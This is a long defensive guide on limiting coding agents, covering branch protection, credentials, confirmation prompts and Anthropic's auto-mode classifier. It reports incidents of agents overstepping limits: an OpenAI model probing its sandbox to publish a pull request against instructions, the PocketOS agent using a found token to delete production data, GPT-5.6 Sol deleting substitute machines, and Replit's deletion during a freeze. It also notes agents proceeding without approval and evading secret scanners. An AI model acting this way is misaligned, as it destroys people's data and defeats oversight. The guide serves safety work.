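A branch alone would not have saved him, because Git stores every local branch, and the log that makes a hard reset recoverable, in the same `.git` directory. A worktree would have shared that directory too. Local history protects against bad edits, but a script that deletes the directory deletes the history with it. Before a long session, the developer should push every commit worth keeping to a server, and copy ignored files and large data sets to a place the agent can't write to.

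The agent also doesn't seem to have ignored its instructions. It worked on a copy, as the developer had asked, and tried to protect linked folders. The originals disappeared because of a bug in the script. Clearer wording might not have prevented this, and a test that only checked whether the agent intended to leave the originals alone would have counted the run as a success until the last two minutes. Anthropic notes that when Claude Code removes one of its own worktrees on Windows, it deletes only the link, not the folder it points to, but this safeguard doesn't cover a cleanup script the model writes.

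### What branch protection refuses

On GitHub, an administrator protects branches by creating a rule for one branch or for all branches that match a pattern, such as `*release*`. By default, the rule blocks only force pushes and deletion, so a team that wants to prevent ordinary pushes to main also has to require pull requests.

GitHub documents several other settings that matter when one of the contributors is an agent:

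| Setting | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
| Do not allow bypassing | Administrators are exempt by default, and so is an agent that uses an administrator's login. |
| Dismiss stale approvals | The agent could add commits after a colleague has approved the pull request. |
| Approval of the most recent push by someone else | The last person to push could otherwise add changes that nobody else has reviewed. |
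| Required status checks from a chosen app | Anyone with write access can otherwise mark a check as passed. |

The first gap, the exemption for administrators, is probably the most common. A coding agent in a terminal usually acts with the developer's own login, and in a small team the developer is often an administrator of the repository. The server then accepts a push to main that it would refuse from a non-administrator. Removing the exemption in the settings is only a partial fix, because the agent may be able to change the settings with an administrator's login. A separate account for the agent, with write access but no administrator rights, solves both problems.

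Giving the agent a separate account also makes approvals more useful. If the agent opens a pull request under the developer's name, GitHub treats the developer as the author and won't accept his approval. With a separate account, he can review the agent's work as he would a colleague's. Someone who works alone and doesn't want a second account can require pull requests without requiring approval, but then an agent with write access can merge its own pull requests.

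GitHub's free plans include branch protection only for public repositories, so a private repository needs a paid plan to back up the written rule with it. On any plan, branch protection covers only the copy on the server and doesn't prevent a hard reset or a deletion on the developer's machine.

### Branch limits in hosted agents

Some agents run on the vendor's machines instead of the developer's, where the vendor can limit pushes before they reach the repository. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code both limit pushes this way.

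| | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code cloud session |
|---|---|---|
| Branch open to pushes | A new `copilot/` branch, or the branch of the pull request where a user mentioned the agent | The session's current working branch |
| How the limit works | The agent can't run `git push` itself and has only a simple push operation | A proxy checks each push and adds the real GitHub credential outside the session's machine |
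| Merging | The agent can't approve or merge | Pull request operations work normally |

Besides limiting which branch Copilot can use, GitHub requires a person to review and merge its draft pull requests, and whoever asked for one can't approve it. By default, the project's automated workflows don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access has looked at it. This keeps unseen changes from using workflows that may have access to deployment keys.

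Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a narrower limit. The proxy restricts which branch a session can push to, but requests from the session's built-in GitHub tools go out with the user's real credentials. The push limit therefore may not prevent a merge, so a team that wants a person to decide on merges should require approval on the server. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* defines the permitted branch as the one configured for the session. Neither description excludes main by name, which is another reason to protect that branch.

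A developer writing for the Japanese cloud company Classmethod noticed that Claude Code's cloud sessions came with GitHub tools he had not set up. His article, *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, warns that denying `git push` in the shell may therefore not stop every push.

Hosted sessions also protect the developer's local files. Anthropic explains that a cloud session normally clones the repository from GitHub and has no access to the local checkout, so the agent can't overwrite or delete uncommitted edits or ignored files there. If the repository has no remote, Claude Code uploads a copy instead.

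The same service can watch a pull request and push fixes when a test fails or a reviewer comments. New commits may therefore arrive after an approval, so a team that turns this feature on should also have the server dismiss stale approvals.

### A pull request in the wrong place

A pull request is a safe destination only if the agent opens it in the right repository. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that published its work on GitHub against its instructions. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions call for a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead.

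The model had no permission to reach outside services, so its sandbox should have stopped it from opening a pull request. Earlier models had given up when blocked, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and opened pull request 287 in the public repository. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions, and later record entries cite it.

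Branch protection could not have prevented this, because the main branch never changed and outsiders can normally propose changes to a public GitHub repository without push access. The harm came from publication, which closing the pull request did not undo. This was an internal model in limited use, so the case doesn't show how often a commercial coding agent would do the same. It does show that text in a project can compete with the user's request, and that a flawed sandbox may not contain a model that keeps trying.

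The instruction "open a pull request" is therefore incomplete for a company that works with both private and public repositories. It should name the repository, and if the work is confidential, the agent's login should have no access to public repositories.

### What the instruction still has to do

Once the server refuses direct pushes, the written rule no longer has to protect the main branch by itself. It still has to cover everything that happens before a push, including the uncommitted edits, the stray files and the choice of starting point. It should also leave merging to a person and rule out the workarounds an agent might try after a refused push. A short addition to the branch rule does both:

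> Open pull requests only in this repository. Do not approve or merge them, and do not turn on automatic merging. After a rejected push, do not change the branch's protection, use another login or look for another way to push.

None of the studies of instruction files discussed so far measured how often agents obey a rule to stay off the main branch. Voria and colleagues found low compliance with development-process rules, but that category combines branch conventions with commit messages and other habits. A team with branch protection can collect its own evidence at little risk, because the server rejects forbidden pushes before they do damage. Each rejection produces the GitHub error "Protected branch update failed", which the team can search for in the agents' session logs. If the error keeps appearing, the agent either isn't receiving the rule or isn't following it, and it may also be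 breaking the rules about hard resets and cleaning, which the server can't enforce.

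## Limiting what the agent does with credentials

Branch protection guards the main branch on one server, but the passwords, keys and tokens on a developer's machine often give access to other systems, such as the production database, the cloud provider and the payment service. An agent can mishandle a credential in several ways, and each needs its own rule, so a general instruction to "be careful with secrets" doesn't help much.

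### Four failures and a rule for each

Suppose the agent has to add refunds to the online shop, which uses a secret key to call a payment service. The agent may write the key directly into the code, since that is the quickest way to make the call work.

> Never write a password, key or token into code, tests or documentation. Read it from an environment variable, and stop with an error if the variable is missing. In tests, use the value `not-a-real-key`.

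An instruction can tell the agent to write code that reads keys from environment variables instead of containing the keys themselves. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. If the agent breaks this rule, the key appears in the diff, where a reviewer or a scanner can find it.

An agent can also commit or log a credential that it didn't write. `git add -A` stages any settings file that isn't on the ignore list, and a debugging line may print every request, including the key.

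> Add files to a commit by name. Run `make scan-secrets` before each commit, and do not skip it with `--no-verify`. Never log environment variables, request headers or connection strings.

The evidence of a breach is then in the commit, or in the logs of the application and the test server. A scan of the repository doesn't cover those logs, so someone has to search them separately.

Reading a credential into the model's context leaves no trace in the repository. When the agent opens a `.env` file or runs `printenv`, the harness adds the output to the context and sends it to whoever runs the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on instructions and scripts for agents, notes that existing detectors do not cover credentials that reach the context this way.

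> Do not open `.env` or key files, and do not run commands that print environment variables. To check that a variable is set, run `test -n "$PAYMENT_KEY" && echo set`. If a credential appears in any output, stop and tell me where, without repeating it.

Only the session log reveals a breach of this rule, and the log itself then contains the credential.

Finally, an agent may find a credential by chance and use it for something nobody authorised. This can do the most damage, and it can happen without any leak.

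> Use only the credentials named in the task, and only for the stated purpose. If a credential is missing or a server rejects it, do not look for another; stop and report the error.

The session log shows where the agent found the credential. The service's own log shows what the agent did with it, but only if the agent has its own login. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which analyses five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, lists missing attribution as one of its four classes of failure, because services can't distinguish the agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses.

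Nobody seems to know how often agents obey rules about credentials, since Voria and colleagues checked only 18 security rules, which is too few to tell. It is safest to assume that agents will sometimes break these rules, so the developer should also limit which credentials the agent can reach.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

The first step is to move credentials out of the working folder, because the agent can still read a `.env` file there even if the ignore file keeps it out of commits. Keys are also often stored in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need a credential and 53% rely on static keys or tokens, which usually stay valid until someone revokes them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted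 24,008 different credentials in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it found them. GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so it has a commercial interest in its figures. The report partly blames setup guides that tell users to paste the key into the file.

Moving one file may not be enough. GitGuardian also analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines, and found each working credential in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. Most of these machines were build servers, so the number may differ on a laptop. Still, an agent with a terminal can usually read the developer's home directory as well as the project, so it is better to run it in a container or under a separate user account that has no copies of the credentials.

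The application still needs a key when the agent tests it, and any command the agent runs can read the environment variables passed to that command. For the refund task, the simplest solution is to use the payment service's test key, which moves no real money. If the agent needs a real service, a program outside its environment can hold the credential and add it to approved requests, as Anthropic's proxy does for pushes from Claude Code's cloud sessions.

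The credentials that the agent does receive should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each one only the access that its task needs:

| Task | Access to give | Access to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the discount and open a pull request | Push branches and open pull requests in one repository | Administrator rights, other repositories |
| Test a change to the database | Read and write a disposable test database | Production data and backups |
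| Investigate an error in production | Read logs from which the team has removed keys and customer data | Deploying, restarting, deleting |
| Point a web address at a new server | Change the settings of that one domain | Databases, storage, billing |

Developers should test a token before giving it to an agent, because the token's label doesn't limit what it can do. They can use the token to make a harmless request that it should not allow, such as listing the production databases, and check that the server refuses.

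A token should also expire soon after the task ends, preferably within hours. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse while the token is valid, but an agent searching old files a month later will find only expired tokens.

Test and production systems need separate credentials, and neither set should work on the other system, so that an agent that confuses the two gets an error. Naming one database `shop-staging` and the other `shop-production` isn't enough if the same password opens both.

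Two scans catch some of the credentials that still end up in the agent's changes. A pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before it saves a commit, can check the changes while they are still on the developer's machine. Because `--no-verify` skips that hook, the server should scan again when someone pushes. GitHub calls this second scan push protection and rejects a push in which it recognises a credential.

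If a credential leaks anyway, the team should replace it. The usual order is to issue a new one, install it wherever programs need it, revoke the old one and search the service's log for use since the leak. If the credential opens production data or a stranger may already have it, the team should revoke it first, even though this interrupts the programs that use it. Many organisations don't revoke leaked credentials. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. It suggests that teams fear breaking the systems that depend on them.

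### Why a later commit doesn't remove a key

When an agent notices a key in a file it has committed, its obvious repair is to delete the line and commit again. But the earlier commit still contains the key, and one command prints the old file:

```
git show 4f2a91c:src/payments.py
```

Removing the key in a new commit makes it easier to find. `git log -p` displays each commit as a diff, so the removed key appears on a line beginning with a minus sign.

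Removing a credential from an old commit changes the identifier of that commit and every commit after it, because Git calculates each identifier from the commit's contents, including the previous commit's identifier. The team then has to force-push the new history, and everyone has to replace their local copy. Squashing the pull request doesn't remove the credential, because GitHub keeps the original commits with the pull request after the merge.

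The situation is better if the agent hasn't pushed yet. It can combine the branch's commits into one and leave the key out:

```
git reset --soft $(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)
# remove the key from src/payments.py
git add src/payments.py
git commit -m "Add refunds"
```

A soft reset moves the branch back but leaves the files as they are. The old commit stays in Git's local log for a while, but a normal push doesn't send it. The same commands are useful after push protection has rejected a push. If the agent instead adds a commit that deletes the key, the next push will be rejected too, because it still includes the earlier commit. If the agent has displayed the key at any point, the key has also reached the model's context, so replacing it is still the cautious choice.

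### What scanning catches and misses

Scanners find credentials in two main ways. Many services issue keys in a recognisable format, for example with a fixed prefix, and a scanner can search for that pattern with few false alarms. A password such as `winter-garden-42` has no such format, so a scanner has to rely on the surrounding code and how random the text looks. Formats tied to a known service accounted for 55.4% of the credentials GitGuardian detected in 2025, so a scanner that searched only for those formats would have missed nearly half.

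False alarms from push protection interrupt people's work, so it makes sense for it to concentrate on well-known formats. GitGuardian credits it with stopping some of the most common credentials and helping to keep the number per repository stable. It also reports that keys from new companies are much more likely to get through, because protection takes time to cover them. For example, it found 113,000 new keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025. Agents often work on projects that use new AI services, so this gap matters more for them than the overall figure suggests.

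A scan of the repository also misses credentials stored elsewhere. In GitGuardian's data on companies' internal leaks, 28% of incidents occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and only 4% appeared both there and in code. An agent could cause such a leak by pasting the output of a failed command into a ticket if that output contains a credential.

Agents can defeat a scanner without intending to leak anything. If the scanner rejects a key, an agent trying to finish its task might split the key into two strings that the program joins later, or add the file to the scanner's list of exceptions. The rule should forbid both:

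> If the scanner reports a credential, do not encode it, split it or add an exception. Remove it from every unpushed commit and tell me which file it was in.

No scanner can detect an agent using a valid credential for the wrong purpose, because the credential need never enter a commit.

### Leak rates with and without agents

GitGuardian found that in 2025, commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked credentials about twice as often as public commits in general. An independent study of agents' pull requests suggests the opposite for agents as a whole.

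| | GitGuardian | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | December 2024 to July 2025 |
| What it counts | Credentials found in public commits | Pull requests with a pattern that looks like a credential |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| All agents studied | Not given | 0.9% |
| Comparison | 1.5% of all public commits | 2.2% of human pull requests |

GitGuardian's 1.5% figure is probably the number of credentials per hundred commits, although GitGuardian describes its percentages as shares of commits that contain a credential. It found 28.65 million new credentials in 1.94 billion commits, which is also 1.5%. On that measure, a commit with ten keys would count ten times.

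The difference also changed during the year. GitGuardian's monthly rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 credentials per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. (The annual average of 3.2% is higher than the August peak, so the monthly and annual figures must use different counts.) GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but it also reports that the rate had peaked before then. The company deserves credit for publishing the convergence, since a persistent gap would help it sell scanners.

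Commit size may explain much of the early gap. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, and so about twice as many places where a key could appear. The comparison also identifies Claude Code's commits by a credit line in the commit message, so if a developer turns that line off, as some projects require, the commit counts as human. The data also don't show whether the agent wrote the key or the developer pasted it in. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool.

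In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests from the AIDev dataset for eight kinds of security weakness. Across five commercial agents, the odds of finding a hardcoded credential were 0.39 times those for human pull requests (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62). More than half of the agents' pull requests came from Codex, which had a rate of only 0.5%. Claude Code's rate was 3.3%, but that is about eight cases in 241 pull requests. Its pull requests were also larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people.

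Kraishan's search covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so it would have missed keys in `.env` and JSON configuration files, where GitGuardian found many. It matched patterns without checking whether a key worked, so a harmless test value could count as a leak. Developers also choose which tasks to give to which agent, and may keep work that involves credentials for themselves. Together the two studies suggest that Claude Code's changes leaked more often in the first half of 2025, partly because they were longer, but they don't support a general claim that agents leak more than people do. Both samples predate the current models.

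### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database with a single request. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of what is known comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

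The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS rented its servers from the cloud company Railway, so the agent needed a Railway token. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

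PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, nobody there knew that it also gave access to every other operation in Railway's API. The agent used the token to send one `volumeDelete` request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production database and the backups.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

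A token restricted to staging, or no token on the machine, would probably have stopped the agent. Branch protection and a repository scan would not have, because the agent hadn't pushed anything.

### Which written rules were in force

Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, writes that the agent ignored instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. The wording that Crane published, which comes from the agent's own reply after the deletion, is narrower. The agent quoted a rule that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and gives force pushes and hard resets as examples. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git operation. A sensible reader would extend the rule to it, as the agent did in its reply, but the quoted rule doesn't mention databases, cloud services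 or tokens.

The reply also quotes an emphatic rule never to guess. That rule clearly applies, but it doesn't specify what to check before a deletion, and a model can treat an assumption as fact without identifying it as a guess.

Crane says that these rules match Cursor's documented system prompt and his project's own rules, but he doesn't reproduce either in full. They may have included a broader prohibition, or one on using credentials from other files. On the published evidence, general rules failed to prevent a deletion, but we don't know whether the agent would have obeyed "If a server refuses a credential, stop and do not look for another".

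### What the companies replied

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work, and argued that a system prompt is only advisory, so enforcement has to come from the API and its tokens. He was harsher about Railway. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, also responded.

| Crane's complaint | Railway's answer |
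|---|---|
| The API deleted a volume at once, without confirmation | The agent used an older route. Users of the dashboard already had 48 hours to undo a deletion, and now API users do too |
| Every token had full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice clear |
| The backups were in the volume they were meant to protect | They only appeared to be unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
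| After 30 hours Railway couldn't say whether recovery was possible | It restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact |

Both sides are partly right about tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, so PocketOS could have used one that worked only in staging. But he lists no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains. Only the login system for third-party applications offers permissions that detailed. A token for managing production domains might therefore have been able to delete production data.

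Railway staff also knew about the immediate deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. The 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard.

Crane also accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes him saying that PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer". Cursor and Anthropic appear not to have responded publicly at the time. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that ABC News asked both for comment but includes no reply from either, and Tom's Hardware hadn't seen a statement from them when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

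Reports disagree about how much data was recovered. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the three months of data since the old backup as permanently lost, and Techzine also reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover it. Both accounts match Crane's first post. A day or two later he announced that Railway had recovered the data, Cooper confirmed it to ABC News, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" again. The later statements are more convincing because Crane had no reason to understate his loss while criticising Railway. PC Gamer describes the restored copy only as a more recent backup, so a small amount of data from just before the deletion may be missing.

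Other customers shouldn't count on getting their data back. The employee in the forum thread described an API deletion as final, and PocketOS recovered its data after a post that millions of people had viewed. A team needs a backup that it controls, in an account that the agent's credentials can't open.

### The evidential value of a "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why. The reply listed its supposed errors and included the line "I violated every principle I was given", which made headlines. Many articles treated this text as an explanation of the accident, but Futurism warned that Crane's account relied heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis.

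A language model answers such a question as it does any other, by generating a plausible continuation of the text in its context. By then the context contained the rules, the commands, a record of the lost volume and a question from an upset user. A reply that admits fault and cites the broken rules fits that context well, whatever caused the deletion. A different model that had deleted nothing would probably produce a similar confession if it were given the same log and asked "Why did you do this?"

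This doesn't make the reply worthless, because parts of it concern events that someone can check:

| Claim in the reply | Better evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | The user's messages |
| The agent did not read Railway's documentation | The list of pages and files it opened |
| The action broke a rule | The full text of the rules |
| The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Anything the model wrote about the volume before the request |

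Only the claim about guessing concerns the cause, and the log may not be enough to verify it. Text the model wrote before the request is better evidence, since neither the result nor Crane's question could have affected it, but it may also leave out what influenced the choice. A stronger method is to recreate the situation with a disposable database, change one detail at a time and run each version repeatedly. If the agent stops deleting the volume when the volume's name contains "production", it becomes more likely that the agent had confused the environments.

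Such replies can include claims that a log could not confirm. In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted live data during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), it then explained that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A log could confirm the empty results and the commands that followed, but not that the agent had "panicked", a familiar word in human apologies.

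The PocketOS reply, as Crane published it, also leaves out an important step. It mentions guessing, the documentation and the unrequested deletion, but not that the agent searched for a token and used one PocketOS had created for domains. A team that relied on this reply to decide what to fix might add a rule about reading the documentation but leave the token where the agent found it.

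## Requiring confirmation before destructive actions

The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database did not ask for confirmation first. The rule "ask before deleting anything" would have covered that case, but it also covers every temporary file and compiled program an agent removes. A developer who has to answer forty such questions will soon stop reading them, so the rule needs a test that identifies the few actions that need confirmation.

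### Four things to check

- Can someone undo the action, and what would still be missing afterwards?
- Does it affect only the agent's working folder, or also colleagues or customers?
- Did the user request this action, or only a goal that it might serve?
- Has the agent checked that the target is the right one?

The last two points match two causes of dangerous actions described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, while an agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect. Anthropic adapted its examples from an internal incident log. In one, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete branches on the server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In another, an agent told "cancel my job" chose the job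 with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

| Action | Way back | Who could lose something | Ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the `build/` folder | Run the build again | Nobody, if the folder holds only build output | No |
| Drop a test table | Run the script that creates the test data | Everyone who uses that database | Only if others share it |
| Run a production migration | A backup, without later changes | All customers | Yes, every time |
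| Remove files the agent did not create | None, if Git doesn't track them and no backup exists | Whoever made them | Yes, with the full list |

The agent should check even the build folder before deleting it. `git ls-files build/` lists any tracked files in the folder, and the agent should also look for links to other folders, because a cleanup script once deleted 48,218 working files through such links. For the test table, the agent should query the server's address and the database name, because a table called `orders_test` can exist in production too.

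The agent should ask before running a production migration, which changes the structure or contents of a live database, even when a script can reverse it. The reverse script may recreate a deleted column, but not the values that were in it. A request to write a migration also doesn't give the agent permission to run it. The agent can often avoid having to ask about unfamiliar files by moving them to a holding folder instead of deleting them, and reporting where they are.

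A rule based on this test could read:

> Before you delete, overwrite or migrate anything, run a read-only command that shows the exact target. Go ahead without asking if nobody else uses the target and either you created it in this session or one documented command rebuilds it. Otherwise, ask first. Always ask before changing production data. If a target I named does not exist, do not choose another.

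The last sentence addresses a case in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of a family of models whose largest member is GPT-5.6 Sol. A user at OpenAI had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find their names where it looked, so it substituted three other machines without asking, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost.

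### A question the developer can answer

"May I run the migration?" leaves the developer to find out what would happen. A useful request gives the exact target, the effect, the way back and the alternatives:

> I would like to run migration 0042 on the production database `shop` at `db1.example.com`. It deletes the column `orders.old_code`, which has a value in 18,204 of 96,510 orders. The reverse migration restores the column but not its values. The last backup finished at 03:00 today, but I have not tested restoring it. I recommend copying the column to a separate table first. Another option is to leave the column in place. I will run the migration if you reply "run 0042". Until then I will not change this database.

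The agent has to get the row counts from a query and the time of the backup from the backup system, or the request will make guesses look precise. The line about the untested backup gives the developer a reason to refuse, and anyone about to approve a deletion needs to see such reasons. Requiring a specific reply prevents an absent-minded "ok" to some other question from starting the migration. The approval should cover this migration only, so the agent has to ask again before running number 0043.

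### A model that asks and a tool that asks

A written rule relies on the model to recognise that a command is destructive, ask for confirmation and wait. A permission prompt comes from the tool, which holds any command that matches a permission setting until someone answers, even if the model has not identified a risk.

A permission prompt is better at stopping the agent than an instruction to ask first, but it may give the developer little information. If the agent has written a cleanup script, the prompt may show only `python cleanup.py`, not what the script will delete. A model that asks for confirmation itself can describe the effect in its question. The two methods work best together, with a rule that tells the agent to explain any destructive command before requesting permission to run it.

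A model that is left to decide when to ask for permission may also fail to wait for the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested this newer model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tasks. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated. These were attack exercises rather than ordinary programming, but an unattended coding agent can also receive an automatic reply, so it is worth adding "Silence, a timeout or an automated message is not approval" to the rule.

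### How carefully people read prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the research vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

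This decline is known as approval fatigue. The testers had less to lose than a developer working on her own project, so the 13.6% may understate how often developers catch such commands. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. The decline during the session is harder to attribute to these test conditions, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who finished sooner.

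Many developers avoid confirmation prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js script, which lets the agent do almost anything without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. A tool that prompts too often may therefore lead users to turn off the prompts that matter along with the rest.

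### A second model in place of the prompt

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most confirmation prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether an action is safe enough to run. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode.

Tools that can't change anything run without a check, as do edits to files inside the project. Anthropic exempts those edits because they can be reviewed through version control, though edits to an ignored settings file can't be. Shell commands, requests to outside services and changes elsewhere on the disk go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already permits them. Rules that would allow any Python script don't apply in auto mode.

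The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a deletion is safe. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attempts to send data out missed |
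|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Sample | 10,000 real tool calls | 52 real actions | 1,000 synthetic attempts |

In a session with 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 17, and both stages together would block about one. But the two stages together also miss a larger share of dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

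In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. A vague request therefore weakens the automatic check as well as the agent's own judgment.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 it missed, the testers stopped 6 and approved 110, so a tired human reviewer would have caught about one in twenty. The difference between auto mode and the testers is far too large for chance to explain, but Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison.

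An independent test gave a much worse result. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, researchers gave Claude Code 128 varied requests based on four tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing build products. The agent took 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 that the researchers considered unauthorised or too risky (81.0%), and it blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%).

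The exemptions explain part of the difference. Only 160 of the actions reached the classifier, and the published rates imply that it missed 64 of the 91 risky ones among them. The other 51 missed actions never reached it. Even so, the classifier's 70% miss rate is far above Anthropic's 17%. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests and used Claude Opus as the main judge, with some checks by people, so a different reading of what the user had permitted would change the figures. Since March, Anthropic has also given the classifier more information, such as the output of `git status` before a hard reset. Still, the test covered the kind of request that developers make every day, so a team shouldn't assume that auto mode will block actions that "clean up" doesn't permit.

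When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to take over. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends instead. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

### What a question costs

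Asking for confirmation is worthwhile if the expected damage it prevents outweighs the interruption. The expected damage prevented is the chance that the action is a mistake, times the chance that the user notices the mistake when asked, times the damage it would do.

Suppose one deletion in 500 is a mistake that loses a team 40 hours of work, and each confirmation question takes a minute to answer. An attentive reader who catches 90% of mistakes saves 4.3 minutes per question on average. A reader who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, saves about 40 seconds, less than the minute spent answering. The first three numbers are invented, but the example shows how fatigue can make a useful question a waste of time. Asking about fewer harmless actions may make people read the remaining questions more carefully.

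By this calculation, an agent should never ask for confirmation before deleting a build folder, because rebuilding it takes a few minutes at most. It should ask before deleting a production database, even if the person reads prompts carelessly, because the damage could amount to thousands of hours. But if the only protection is a person who refuses one dangerous command in seven, the expected loss is still large, so the team should also block the agent's access to the database.

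Questions also delay work. An agent that stops at eight in the evening to ask about a temporary file may do nothing until morning. Anthropic reports that people on its business plans who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more pull requests, although keener users may have been the first to adopt it. In one of its test environments for GPT-5.6, OpenAI counts a request for confirmation as avoiding the task if the agent already has what it needs and no policy or ambiguity requires a question.

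### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction not to change anything. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's platform, which lets people build software by describing it. He documented the experiment in posts, and most of the details come only from him.

Lemkin wrote that he had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change the production system. According to Fortune, the agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When he questioned it, the agent replied that it had acted without the human approval he required.

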